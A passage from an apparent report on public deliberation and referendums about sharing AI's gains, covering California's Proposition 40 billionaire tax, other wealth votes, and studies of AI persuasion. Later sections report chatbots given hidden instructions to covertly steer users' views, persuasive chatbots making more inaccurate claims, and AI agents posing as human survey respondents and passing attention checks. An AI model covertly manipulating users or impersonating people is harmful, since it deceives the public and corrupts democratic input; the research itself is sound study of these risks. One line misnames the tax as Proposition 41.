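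Campaigners in Britain and Ireland have called for national or standing assemblies on AI, while Landemore and Tang want a global one on how fast AI should advance. Whether an assembly is national or global matters more for money than for safety rules, because it decides who has a claim. If a global assembly had 100 seats allocated in proportion to population, each would represent about 82 million people. The United States would have four members, Britain would probably have one, and Ireland would have about a one in fifteen chance of having any. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so 96 of the 100 members would be dividing wealth that belongs largely to companies in another country. They might well start with the poorest regions, as 64% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's global survey wanted to do, but the US Congress would have little reason to follow their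 advice.

A national assembly, such as a British one, could recommend any division of the gains from AI, but its government could tax only the profits and shareholders within its reach. The assembly's advice would do nothing for people in countries without AI companies. Ireland is unusual because several large American technology companies run their European business from there and pay tax there, so an Irish assembly might have more to divide than the country's size suggests.

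Recruitment would be harder for a global assembly too. Norway's organisers could reach people through a state-approved digital mailbox, but no list of the world's adults exists. Organisers could pick places at random and then households within them, as the researchers did in Tanzania, and send interviewers to the door. Each visit would cost more than a text message but might persuade more people to accept.

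Nobody yet knows how large the gains from AI will be, so a standing assembly would have one advantage over a single series of weekends. Its members could recommend a modest dividend now and reconsider the amount once the fund's returns became clear. On Norway's panel, 89% of those who voted wanted parliament to use assemblies more often and, if they prove effective, to make them permanent. The panel also proposed letting the whole population vote on major questions of principle. A permanent assembly would be easier to lobby than one that disbands after a few months, so its members would need to change regularly. Each new group would then have to learn the subject, and the permanent staff who briefed them would gain influence over what they learned.

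## Referendums on taxing and sharing wealth

Governments find it much harder to ignore a referendum than a mini-public. Norway's government, for example, could leave the Future Panel out of its summary of the year's report on the oil fund. In referendums, voters have decided whether to tax the fortunes of technology billionaires, whether to pay everyone a basic income and whether a state may spend the earnings of its oil fund. Far more people took part in these votes than in any mini-public. Both sides campaigned, so the results show how proposals to share wealth fare once their opponents have made their case.

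### California's tax on billionaires

On 3 November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires. SEIU-UHW, a union of health workers, proposed it to replace federal health funding that the union expected the state to lose. According to the California Secretary of State's voter guide entry, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the tax would have covered billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, even if they later moved away. It generally left out real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and 90% of the revenue had to go to health care. Many of the state's few hundred billionaires grew rich as executives or investors in technology companies, so the measure was probably the closest thing yet to a referendum on the gains from AI.

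Voters had to judge the tax without knowing how much it would raise. The union expected $100 billion, while Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* cites an estimate of $40 billion before any loss of income tax. State analysts forecast tens of billions, and thought that billionaires who left might cost the state up to $1 billion a year in income tax. At $1 billion a year, $40 billion would cover forty years of losses. But almost all the new money had to go to health care, while the losses would reduce the budget that also pays for schools and prisons. In August, NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026) wrongly put the likely revenue at "tens of millions of dollars", about a thousandth of the state analysts' forecast.

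A small majority supported the measure at first. KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax* reported 52% support in an early survey by the University of California, Berkeley. In May, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) found 54% support among likely voters. Support was lower by the autumn.

| Poll or vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, August | 48% | 41% |
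| PPIC, early September | 52% | 46% |
| NBC, late September | 48% | 38% |
| PPIC, mid-October | 46% | 52% |
| Election result | 47.2% | 52.8% |

Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026) compares the two PPIC polls. They give the clearest sign of a change because the same organisation ran both. If each poll reached about a thousand likely voters, chance alone would produce a six-point fall about once in a hundred times. The October poll was within about a point of the result, so the last weeks of advertising seem to have moved few votes overall.

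Political Wire's *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority* (2026) reports that the NBC poll found 14% undecided. The referendum result is almost exactly what it would have been if all of them had voted no. Some supporters probably changed sides too, but people who are unsure about a new tax can easily avoid the risk by voting against it.

### The rival measures

Billionaires also paid to put two other measures on the ballot. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes, and banned new taxes that escape the state's spending limit. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including shares and other financial assets, and most retroactive taxes. According to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, Proposition 42 would also void any conflicting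 measure on the same ballot that won fewer yes votes. Proposition 40 therefore needed both a majority and more yes votes than its rivals. In September, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026), likely voters favoured the tax and both of the measures that could cancel it.

Supporters of Proposition 42 could make their case with little mention of billionaires. The *Argument in Favor of Proposition 42*, which the measure's backers wrote for the California Secretary of State's voter guide, begins by urging people to protect their "retirement and life savings". Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, exempted ordinary retirement accounts, and hardly any voter had enough money to owe it. The argument was accurate, since the state constitution did allow lawmakers to tax savings, but a hurried reader could easily have thought that Proposition 40 would tax theirs.

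Hwang (2026), in *It's official*, reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's proposed tax on their wealth, more than ten times what its supporters spent. One committee raised over $333 million from billionaires to oppose the tax, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), and nearly a third came from Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, had already started to cut their ties with California. Mark Zuckerberg promised to stay for eight years and made a deal with Meta that would help him pay the tax without giving up his stake in the company.

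Donations of this size can make sense on selfish grounds. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so spending $100 million to defeat the tax would pay for itself if it raised the chance of defeat by one percentage point. No supporter had a comparable sum at stake, since $40 billion shared among some 39 million Californians comes to about $1,000 each in health care.

Some opponents of the tax had no fortune to protect. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, tried to keep it off the ballot and endorsed Proposition 42. Planned Parenthood and the largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, though the state Democratic Party and the labour federation backed it.

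Voters rejected Proposition 41, the tax measure, by 52.8% to 47.2%. The Associated Press called the result on 9 November and later put the vote for Proposition 42 at 51.3%. These shares could still change slightly before California certifies its counts in mid-December. Because the tax failed on its own, no court had to decide whether Proposition 42 would have voided it.

A voter survey cited by ABC News found that about half of those with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, while close to six in ten of those above that level opposed it. Most voters under 30 said yes, and about seven in ten aged 65 or over said no. In Meltzer and Richard's model, people compare only what they would pay with what they would receive, so nearly everyone would have voted for a tax on a few hundred people. The model does not easily account for voters like a man who repaired car windows near Sacramento,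 who said that he would like billionaires to have less money but did not believe that the tax would work.

### New payments and old ones

Electorates elsewhere have rejected most proposals to share wealth more equally, and by wider margins than in California. They have been much more supportive of payments that people already receive.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1976 | Save part of the state's oil revenue in a permanent fund | 66% |
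| Alaska, 1999 | Use some of the fund's earnings for the state budget | 17% |
| Switzerland, 2016 | An unconditional basic income | 23% |
| Switzerland, 2024 | A thirteenth monthly state pension payment each year | 58% |
| Oregon, 2024 | A tax on large companies' sales, paid out equally to residents | 22% |
| Hamburg, 2025 | A three-year trial of basic income | 37% |
| Switzerland, 2025 | A 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs | 22% |

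Supporters of the Swiss basic income proposal argued that machines would make jobs scarce, and some of them marched through Zurich dressed as robots. The proposal asked the state to guarantee everyone a dignified life but gave no amount. This did not prevent an argument about cost, because the campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. The government used that figure to estimate the cost at 208 billion francs a year, nearly a third of the national income. Every canton voted no, on a turnout of about 47%.

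Hamburg's far more modest proposal would have given about 2,000 residents a basic income for three years, at a cost of around €50 million, or some €26 per person in the city. Voters rejected it on a turnout of about 44%. On the same day they approved a law committing Hamburg to climate neutrality by 2040, so they were not simply rejecting anything new. The yes votes came from only about 16% of eligible voters, so the proposal also fell short of the one-fifth that Hamburg requires when a referendum does not coincide with an election.

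Oregon's Measure 118 was the closest of these to an AI dividend. It would have taxed companies at 3% of their sales in the state above $25 million and divided the revenue equally among residents, giving each an estimated $1,600 a year. Opponents argued that companies would pass the tax on to customers. A family of four that spent $64,000 a year would have received $6,400, enough to cover a 10% rise in prices, but families could not be sure how much prices would rise. Leaders of both parties opposed the measure.

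The Young Socialists proposed the Swiss inheritance tax, which would have paid for climate policy. Only a few thousand people had fortunes above the threshold, yet 78% of voters rejected it, on a turnout of about 43%. Opponents warned that heirs would have to sell family firms and that rich people would leave. Opponents in California made much the same argument, but it persuaded many more people in Switzerland.

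The thirteenth pension payment was also new spending, but it enlarged a pension that older people already received and younger people expected. Turnout was 58%. The proposal left parliament to decide how to fund the payment, so voters did not have to approve a tax. South Korea's panel members had a similar choice between pension plans and also preferred the larger pension.

Alaska's history suggests how a new payment becomes established. The state earned about $900 million from selling drilling rights in 1969 and soon spent it, and many residents thought politicians had wasted the money. In 1976, before anyone had promised a dividend, voters approved a constitutional amendment by 75,588 votes to 38,518. It put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a fund whose principal the state could invest but never spend.

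Alaska's legislature created the dividend in 1980, and the state has never held a referendum on whether to have one. The first version would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers, and the state paid everyone an equal $1,000 that year instead.

In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. In the advisory vote, 83% said no. People feared that the plan would shrink their payments. Politicians did not go against the result until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete for money in each annual budget, and in 2018 lawmakers began to draw on the earnings for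 public services. The constitution still protects the fund's principal, under an amendment that voters approved before the dividend existed.

A government that wanted an AI dividend to last could follow the same order, creating a fund first, starting payments soon after and holding a vote once people relied on them. But critics could reasonably object that the government would be using people's attachment to their payments to settle a question it had not consulted them about.

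Few referendums have been held on taxing and sharing wealth, and their results depend on who wrote the proposals as well as what was in them. Swiss voters have rejected about nine in ten citizens' initiatives, most of them on subjects unrelated to wealth. Campaigners who want attention may propose a 50% tax when the median voter would accept 10%. Alaska's 1976 amendment, by contrast, came from a legislature that needed voters to approve it.

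### Which taxes on the rich pass

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires' wealth, on the same day that they approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent an existing tax on high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) puts the threshold for the income tax at $371,000 for an individual. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes. Unlike Proposition 40, these three measures tax income rather than wealth.

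That difference could matter a great deal for AI, since much of the gain so far is in shares that their owners have not sold, and an income tax misses that gain until they sell. But the type of tax does not fully explain the votes. In 2022 Californians rejected an extra 1.75% tax on income above $2 million by 58% to 42% (Ballotpedia, *California ballot measures*), while Massachusetts voters approved a tax on the rich (Auxier 2022, *Lessons From the 2022 State Ballot Measures*).

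Voters seem to care who pays. In 2012 Californians rejected a plan to fund schools by raising taxes on about 60% of the state's taxpayers. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 38, State Income Tax Increase for Education Funding Initiative (2012)* gives the certified result as 71.3% to 28.7%. On the same ballot they approved a rival school measure that raised income tax only on high earners and added a quarter of a cent to the sales tax. In 2016 they extended the income tax increase by a larger majority, and Proposition 3 has now made it permanent. Like the Alaskan dividend, the tax became easier to defend after some years.

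Voters also want to know where the money will go. Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) quotes the campaign strategist Brandon Castillo, who thinks voters will pay for a good cause if they believe the money will reach it. Local taxes for public transport in the San Francisco area and for firefighters in Los Angeles passed on the same day. Similarly, in 2020, a statewide tax on business property narrowly failed while voters approved at least 173 local measures for new spending and borrowing, according to KPBS (2020).

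Proposition 40 reserved its money for health care and still lost. The political scientist Thad Kousser calls this an "unforced error", because the measure gave almost everything to one part of the budget while other parts would have lost income tax revenue if billionaires left. The tax was also exempt from the rule that reserves a share of state revenue for schools, and the teachers' union opposed it. Reserving money for one purpose reassures the people who care about it but gives everyone else a reason to object. An equal dividend would at least include everyone, though Oregon voters rejected one.

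### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, dozens of American towns and counties voted on the data centres that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) by Capital B, a non-profit news organisation.

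Few voters name AI as their top national priority, but these votes were about a building near their homes. Residents could picture the noise and the bill, while the gains would go mostly to shareholders and customers elsewhere. Voters rejected the distant gains in both cases, even though the billionaire tax offered the opposite balance, with benefits spread across the state's health system and a cost that depended on what a few hundred people would do.

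The votes on data centres are poor evidence of how people would divide AI wealth, because voters were deciding whether and where to build. Someone who voted no may have had no objection to the company's profits, or may have thought the town would receive too little of them. A ballot measure that included a payment to residents could separate these motives. If a data centre paid $10 million a year to a town of 10,000 people, each resident could receive $1,000 a year, and the vote would show how many still opposed it.

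Local voters have one advantage over a state that taxes wealth. A company that needs land, power and planning permission in a particular place can't use that site without agreeing to local terms. Liam Byrne's proposal for Britain relies on the same kind of leverage. But a company that loses one vote can build in the next county, so forty separate refusals can move data centres around without making anyone share the profits. Towns that compete for the same project may also accept worse terms to win it.

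### How much the money mattered

Opponents of the California tax had ten times as much money as its supporters, and they won. Supporters immediately attributed the result to the money, but the effect of campaign spending is hard to isolate because people decide how much to spend partly by looking at the polls.

Suppose that advertising against a measure always lowers its support by 5 points. Opponents ignore one measure with 70% support and another with 20%, but they spend heavily against a third with 54%, which ends with 49%. The two measures they ignored average 45%, so a researcher who compared the results would conclude that hostile advertising had raised support by 4 points. Spending by supporters will also look ineffective, even when it works, if they spend most when they expect to lose.

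Early research ran into this difficulty. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing them, and many scholars concluded that only money spent against a measure has much effect. Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent for or Against a Proposition?* (2006) avoided the problem by comparing areas of California that saw different amounts of television advertising about the same measure. It found that advertising for a measure worked at least as well as advertising against it.

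John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Financing Direct Democracy*, which covers Californian propositions from 1976 to 2004. They isolated the part of spending that did not depend on a measure's chances and checked the result against early polls. Spending substantially affected the results, whether it supported or opposed a measure. The cleanest evidence comes from a field experiment in Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton's *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015), in which an advocacy group sent campaign material to randomly chosen Oregon precincts. The material changed votes both for and against measures.

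These studies make it likely that $378 million had some effect on Proposition 40, and even a small effect could have been enough to defeat it. If just under 3% of voters had switched from no to yes, the tax would have won a majority, though it would still have had to outpoll Proposition 42. Support fell by twice that much between September and October. If about twelve million people voted on the measure and the campaign caused the whole fall, each lost vote cost roughly $500. Research on smaller campaigns can't show whether the last hundred million dollars had any effect.

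Other facts suggest that money alone does not explain the results. The same donors backed Proposition 41, which lost, and Proposition 42, which won by less than three points. In 2022 the ride-hailing company Lyft spent tens of millions of dollars supporting the tax on incomes above $2 million, which lost badly. Newsom had appeared in an advertisement against that tax, and Lookout reported that support fell in the polls after the advertisement began. Newsom also opposed Proposition 40, as did the billionaires who spent money on the race, so comparing the two votes cannot fully separate his influence from the effect of their spending.

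Measures also lose support even without unusual spending. KQED's analysis of the 2022 defeat cites the election analyst Paul Mitchell, who observed that Californian ballot measures often lose ground as election day approaches. In Dallas, support for a child bond and a $15 minimum wage fell over a single weekend with balanced briefings and no advertisements. Part of the fall in support for the billionaire tax may therefore be the usual effect of voters hearing opposing arguments.

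Whether that shift reflects learning or manipulation depends on which arguments changed people's minds. A voter who concluded that some billionaires would leave had learned of a risk that state analysts also thought possible, but one who voted no to protect an ordinary pension was mistaken. The polls do not distinguish between these voters, though a survey with a few factual questions could. Researchers have begun to test how well chatbots persuade voters. If chatbots can do this cheaply, a campaign's spending will become a poorer guide to its influence.

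Money also affects which questions reach the ballot, an effect that studies of advertising cannot detect. Collecting enough signatures for a statewide initiative in California costs millions of dollars, so the rich can decide which questions voters see as well as how campaigns present them. Billionaires faced a tax at the start of the year, but by the end of it they had won a constitutional ban on taxes of that kind. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes the ban as a new obstacle to any future attempt. Only another public vote can repeal it, not the legislature.

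### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

In June 2026 the union offered to lower its tax from 5% to 2%. Newsom's office said the proposal was still fundamentally flawed, and the talks collapsed, so voters never got to consider the lower rate. Some of the 52.8% who voted no may have wanted a lower rate, others a share for schools, and others no wealth tax at all. The union plans to return in 2028 if the legislature does not fund health care, but the result gives it little help in deciding what to change. An assembly could have voted separately on the rate and how to split the revenue, and amended both. Citizen panels in Oregon have reviewed ballot measures for other voters, but they could not amend the text either.

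Putting more measures on the ballot does not solve this if the rule for combining them is poor. Suppose that 35 of 100 voters want only the billionaire tax and 40 want only the ban on wealth taxes. Another 17 vote for both but prefer the tax, and 8 vote against both. The tax gets 52 votes and the ban gets 57, so the ban wins under the clause in Proposition 42, although 52 voters prefer the tax and only 40 clearly prefer the ban.

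Switzerland avoids this outcome by letting voters approve both an initiative and its counter-proposal, then answer a third question about which one they prefer if both pass. In the example, the tax would win. An American state that voted on an AI fund could adopt the same rule, but it would have to do so before the companies drafted their counter-proposal.

A referendum also applies only within the jurisdiction that holds it. Proposition 40 was meant to cover people who had left, by taxing everyone who had been a resident on 1 January, ten months before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to that date and thought the outcome uncertain. Proposition 42 now restricts such retroactive taxes, so people targeted by a future tax could have time to leave before it took effect.

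The ban matters for AI because many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. A state version of Sanders's levy, which takes shares in companies, would probably be an unlawful tax on business interests, although courts would have to decide. Californians could still tax AI profits or the capital gains of people who sell shares, because those are taxes on income. The ban binds only the state, so Congress could still pass Sanders's bill.

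A referendum leaves out people in other countries, and often some residents too. About a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals who cannot vote in federal referendums, though the basic income was meant for the whole population.

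## Experiments on persuasion, false participants and organisers' influence

Opponents of California's billionaire tax had to buy advertising to reach voters. AI companies already reach people through their chatbots, and could in principle use the chatbots to argue about a tax on their own profits. Anyone with a stake in the result could use AI agents to pose as members of the public, and a company could supply the software that moderates a public discussion. Researchers have studied persuasion most closely, measuring how much conversations with chatbots change people's views on policy.

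### Eight weeks of hints and one conversation

The experiment closest to a vote on AI wealth concerned universal basic income. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, a randomly chosen group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else kept an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of those with the unmodified chatbot had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other participants chatted about autumn.

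Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The hints changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the conversation changed it by 21 points.

The hints had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a subject related to jobs and money. After five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to the service to create more chances, but four in ten people in the group still never saw a mention. Those who did see one shifted their views by only about 0.07 SD, and people whose conversations offered more chances shifted no further than the rest, so passing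 remarks in a chat are apparently less persuasive than arguments.

Even if every voter had used the same biased chatbot, a one-point shift would not have reversed the result on Proposition 40, which fell 2.8 points short of a majority. The company would also have lost some goodwill, since people in the hinting group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These effects were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but more than three times as large as the change in opinion.

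A determined company could probably influence people more than the researchers did, since the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not retrain the model. But they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than usual.

The open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 SD against it and opponents 0.22 SD towards it. Support for unconditional payments also fell in Tanzania and Dallas, where participants heard both sides. Cash payments may be easier to argue against than for, whoever makes the argument. If so, a fall in support for an AI dividend after a public event would not show whether anyone had manipulated the participants.

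### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns have always tried to persuade people, so chatbots matter most if they do it better or more cheaply than advertisements. In 2025 the two seemed about equal. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

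Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points on average, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots moved opinion against a $15 minimum wage by about 14 points and an advertisement moved it by 6, though the advertisement's figure came from the 2025 experiments, with an adjustment for differences between the participants. Both comparisons favour the chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what fits into a one-minute video. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. The models almost always followed their instructions to persuade, and Anthropic's were the most persuasive.

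A study of elections that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 included an experiment on a real ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. According to Smithsonian magazine, conversations with chatbots moved opinion on the measure by roughly 10 to 14 points, but moved Trump and Harris supporters by less than four points towards the other candidate. Scientific American reports that the ballot experiment had about 500 participants and produced the largest shift in the study. People have firmer views on presidential candidates than on psychedelics, and their views on a new AI fund would also be less firm.

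*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study and covers many more subjects. British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements, for nine minutes on average, and the researchers collected 76,977 responses. The average version of the chatbot moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained a month later. If the effect of open conversations about basic income fades at a rate between this one and that of the 2025 American experiment, 8 to 12 of the 21 points would remain after about a month. A campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote would lose much less of its effect.

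The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved agreement by 15.9 points. It made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average version made about six, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true. This effect may depend on the model, since an instruction to rely on facts gave no overall advantage in the 2026 American experiments.

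A campaign must also get people to open the conversation. The 2025 American study estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. At those prices, changing the votes of 3% of some twelve million Californians would cost $17 million to $27 million by chatbot and $36 million by ordinary campaigning. The estimates can't hold for a very large campaign. At $100 a vote, the $378 million that billionaires spent against Proposition 40 would have changed 3.8 million votes, nearly a third of all those cast. According to the study, ordinary campaigning is also much easier to expand. Few people talk to chatbots about politics of their own accord. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited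 by Velez and colleagues.

A warning can weaken the effect of a persuasive conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told a randomly chosen subset of 3,208 Americans that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a political question. The warned participants changed their views about half as much as the others, who moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not clearly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling some of them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

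An official referendum booklet could carry such a warning at almost no cost. But participants in the experiments read the warning just before the conversation, while a voter might read the booklet weeks earlier. The experiments also did not include a chatbot that gave balanced answers, so they can't show whether a warning would make people ignore good information too.

### Respondents who may not exist

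Someone who can't change public opinion might try to fake it. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as if it were a person. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless respondents. The experiment showed that such agents could work, but it did not measure how common they were.

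In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among online survey respondents. They first gave twelve detection tests to 211 people who took a survey in person and to a range of AI agents, and kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed. Then they bought 893 responses from seven survey platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. The figure was 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Some of these respondents were probably people who pasted in their answers, so the figures are not exact counts of agents.

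The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Including the suspect respondents nearly doubled the average rating on the Mechanical Turk service. Without them, the remaining respondents no longer differed clearly from people tested in person.

Of Verasight's 105 respondents, nine (8.6%) failed a test for automated respondents. In its June survey, 69% supported taking half the shares of AI companies. If the same share of those respondents were AI agents, support among people would be between 66% (if every agent supported the proposal) and about 75% (if every agent opposed it). Support would be well above half either way, so the missing information on costs is a better reason to doubt the 69% than automated respondents are.

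Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it is much easier for a false participant to complete one survey than to stay in a panel that checks identities and tracks members' behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's work rejected their reply. Even so, the figures for Prolific support their argument, while those for the Mechanical Turk service support Westwood's. The danger from false participants depends on how carefully a platform checks who its members are.

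Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to design an agent that could pass them, and they never detected it. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1, so nobody could profit from using it. That should deter people who cheat for money, but it might not deter a company with billions at stake in a public consultation on AI wealth. At the same price, 10,000 responses would cost $62,300. Agents whose designers had not seen the tests failed every time, so organisers should keep their tests private and change them often.

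*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human. An online consultation that asks only for an email address has even less protection, and nobody can tell from the number of submissions how many people sent them. Organisers can limit the effect of fake submissions by looking for new arguments instead of counting supporters, since a good point about pension savings is worth considering whoever wrote it.

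A mini-public is much harder to flood with false participants, because only people invited by the organisers can take part. Meeting in person removes nearly all doubt about who is present. Online sessions are less secure, because an invited member could read out arguments a chatbot had written. That would give the chatbot's maker some influence over one member but would not create extra members.

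### Software that runs the discussion

AI can also help a public deliberate. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts the group will endorse. The members then write criticisms, and the system revises the draft.

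*Habermolt* (2026), which reviews AI mediation tools, notes that participants in a large British study preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the AI's revised statements won more approval than its first drafts, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority more than its share. For example, if one person in a group of five opposed an AI dividend, that person's concerns might take up a third of the final statement instead of a fifth.

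A system designed to win approval might produce statements as vague as the Norwegian panel's "fixed percentage". Organisers could guard against this by asking the system to draft statements that answer a specific question, such as how large a stake the state should take.

AI moderation also makes the moderator's influence harder to detect. In São Tomé, researchers could see the effect of discussion leaders because different groups had different leaders. If one model drafts the statements for every group, any slant would push all the groups in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it. The company that trains the model or whoever writes its instructions could introduce such a slant. Organisers could randomly assign groups to models from rival companies or to human facilitators, then check whether the results differ. They could also publish the members' anonymous opinions so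 that others can run them through a different model.

Organisers could copy the design of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026). Before an online group discussion, some participants reflect on the subject in a dialogue with an AI, some do a fixed reflection exercise and others do neither. Comparing the first two groups would show whether any benefit comes from the AI or just from time to think.

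AI can process thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, but people who didn't follow the discussion would learn nothing from it, and learning is the main reason to hold a deliberation instead of a survey. The company behind the representatives would also influence what thousands of people appeared to think.

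### Briefings, experts and question order

The persuasion experiments suggest how organisers can influence a mini-public without any AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument instead of holding a conversation, and the texts written by one model moved agreement by about 7 points. Tanzania's thirty-minute video, which gave both sides, did not change average opinion. The comparison is rough because the British participants answered immediately and the Tanzanians weeks later, but it suggests that whether a briefing gives both sides matters more than its length.

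Reviewers who check a briefing only for errors may miss bias in what it leaves out. In the British study, the chatbots' persuasiveness did not come from false claims, so a booklet could probably steer readers using only true statements, for example by giving the annual payment from an AI fund but omitting the loss to people's retirement savings. A better check is to show the draft to a random sample of people outside the mini-public and compare their opinions with those of people who have not read it. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, two groups of 400 people would usually be enough to detect a five-point shift. A shift would give reviewers a reason to look again, but it would not prove the briefing unfair, because the facts may favour one side.

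Experts may influence participants more than the booklet does. Conversations with a chatbot moved opinion 41% to 52% more than texts by the same model, perhaps because people could raise their own doubts and get answers. If human experts have the same advantage, the sessions where participants question them need at least as much scrutiny as the booklet. Neither the Tanzanian experiment nor the evaluation of the Austrian council measured how much the choice of experts matters.

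The order of questions can change the result of a deliberative poll even when it does not change the effect of deliberation. Suppose support for an AI fund falls from 60% to 52% after deliberation when the survey asks about the fund first. If an earlier question about retirement savings lowers support by 4 points both before and after deliberation, it falls from 56% to 48%. Support drops 8 points in both cases, but only the first version ends with majority support. Organisers can give random halves of the sample different question orders and publish both results. Verasight did something similar when it mentioned Senator Sanders to only half its respondents.

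When majority preferences in an assembly form a cycle, the chair can influence the outcome by choosing the order of votes. Balanced evidence does not prevent this, but a rule that members adopt before they know the options makes it much harder.

### The companies' case for taking part

Deliberation on distributing AI's gains creates an unusual conflict of interest. The companies that would have to share their gains also make the chatbots that voters may consult and the systems that could moderate an assembly. Several of these companies have been partners in Stanford's forums, and people who grew rich from technology companies paid for much of the campaign against California's tax.

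AI companies seem willing to share some of the gains, which makes bias harder to recognise. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that has studied guaranteed income. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly because AI companies have a plausible interest in it. A basic income paid for by ordinary taxpayers would cost an AI company far less than giving up half its shares. A slanted chatbot might therefore favour cash payments over public ownership, and users would be unlikely to see this as self-interest.

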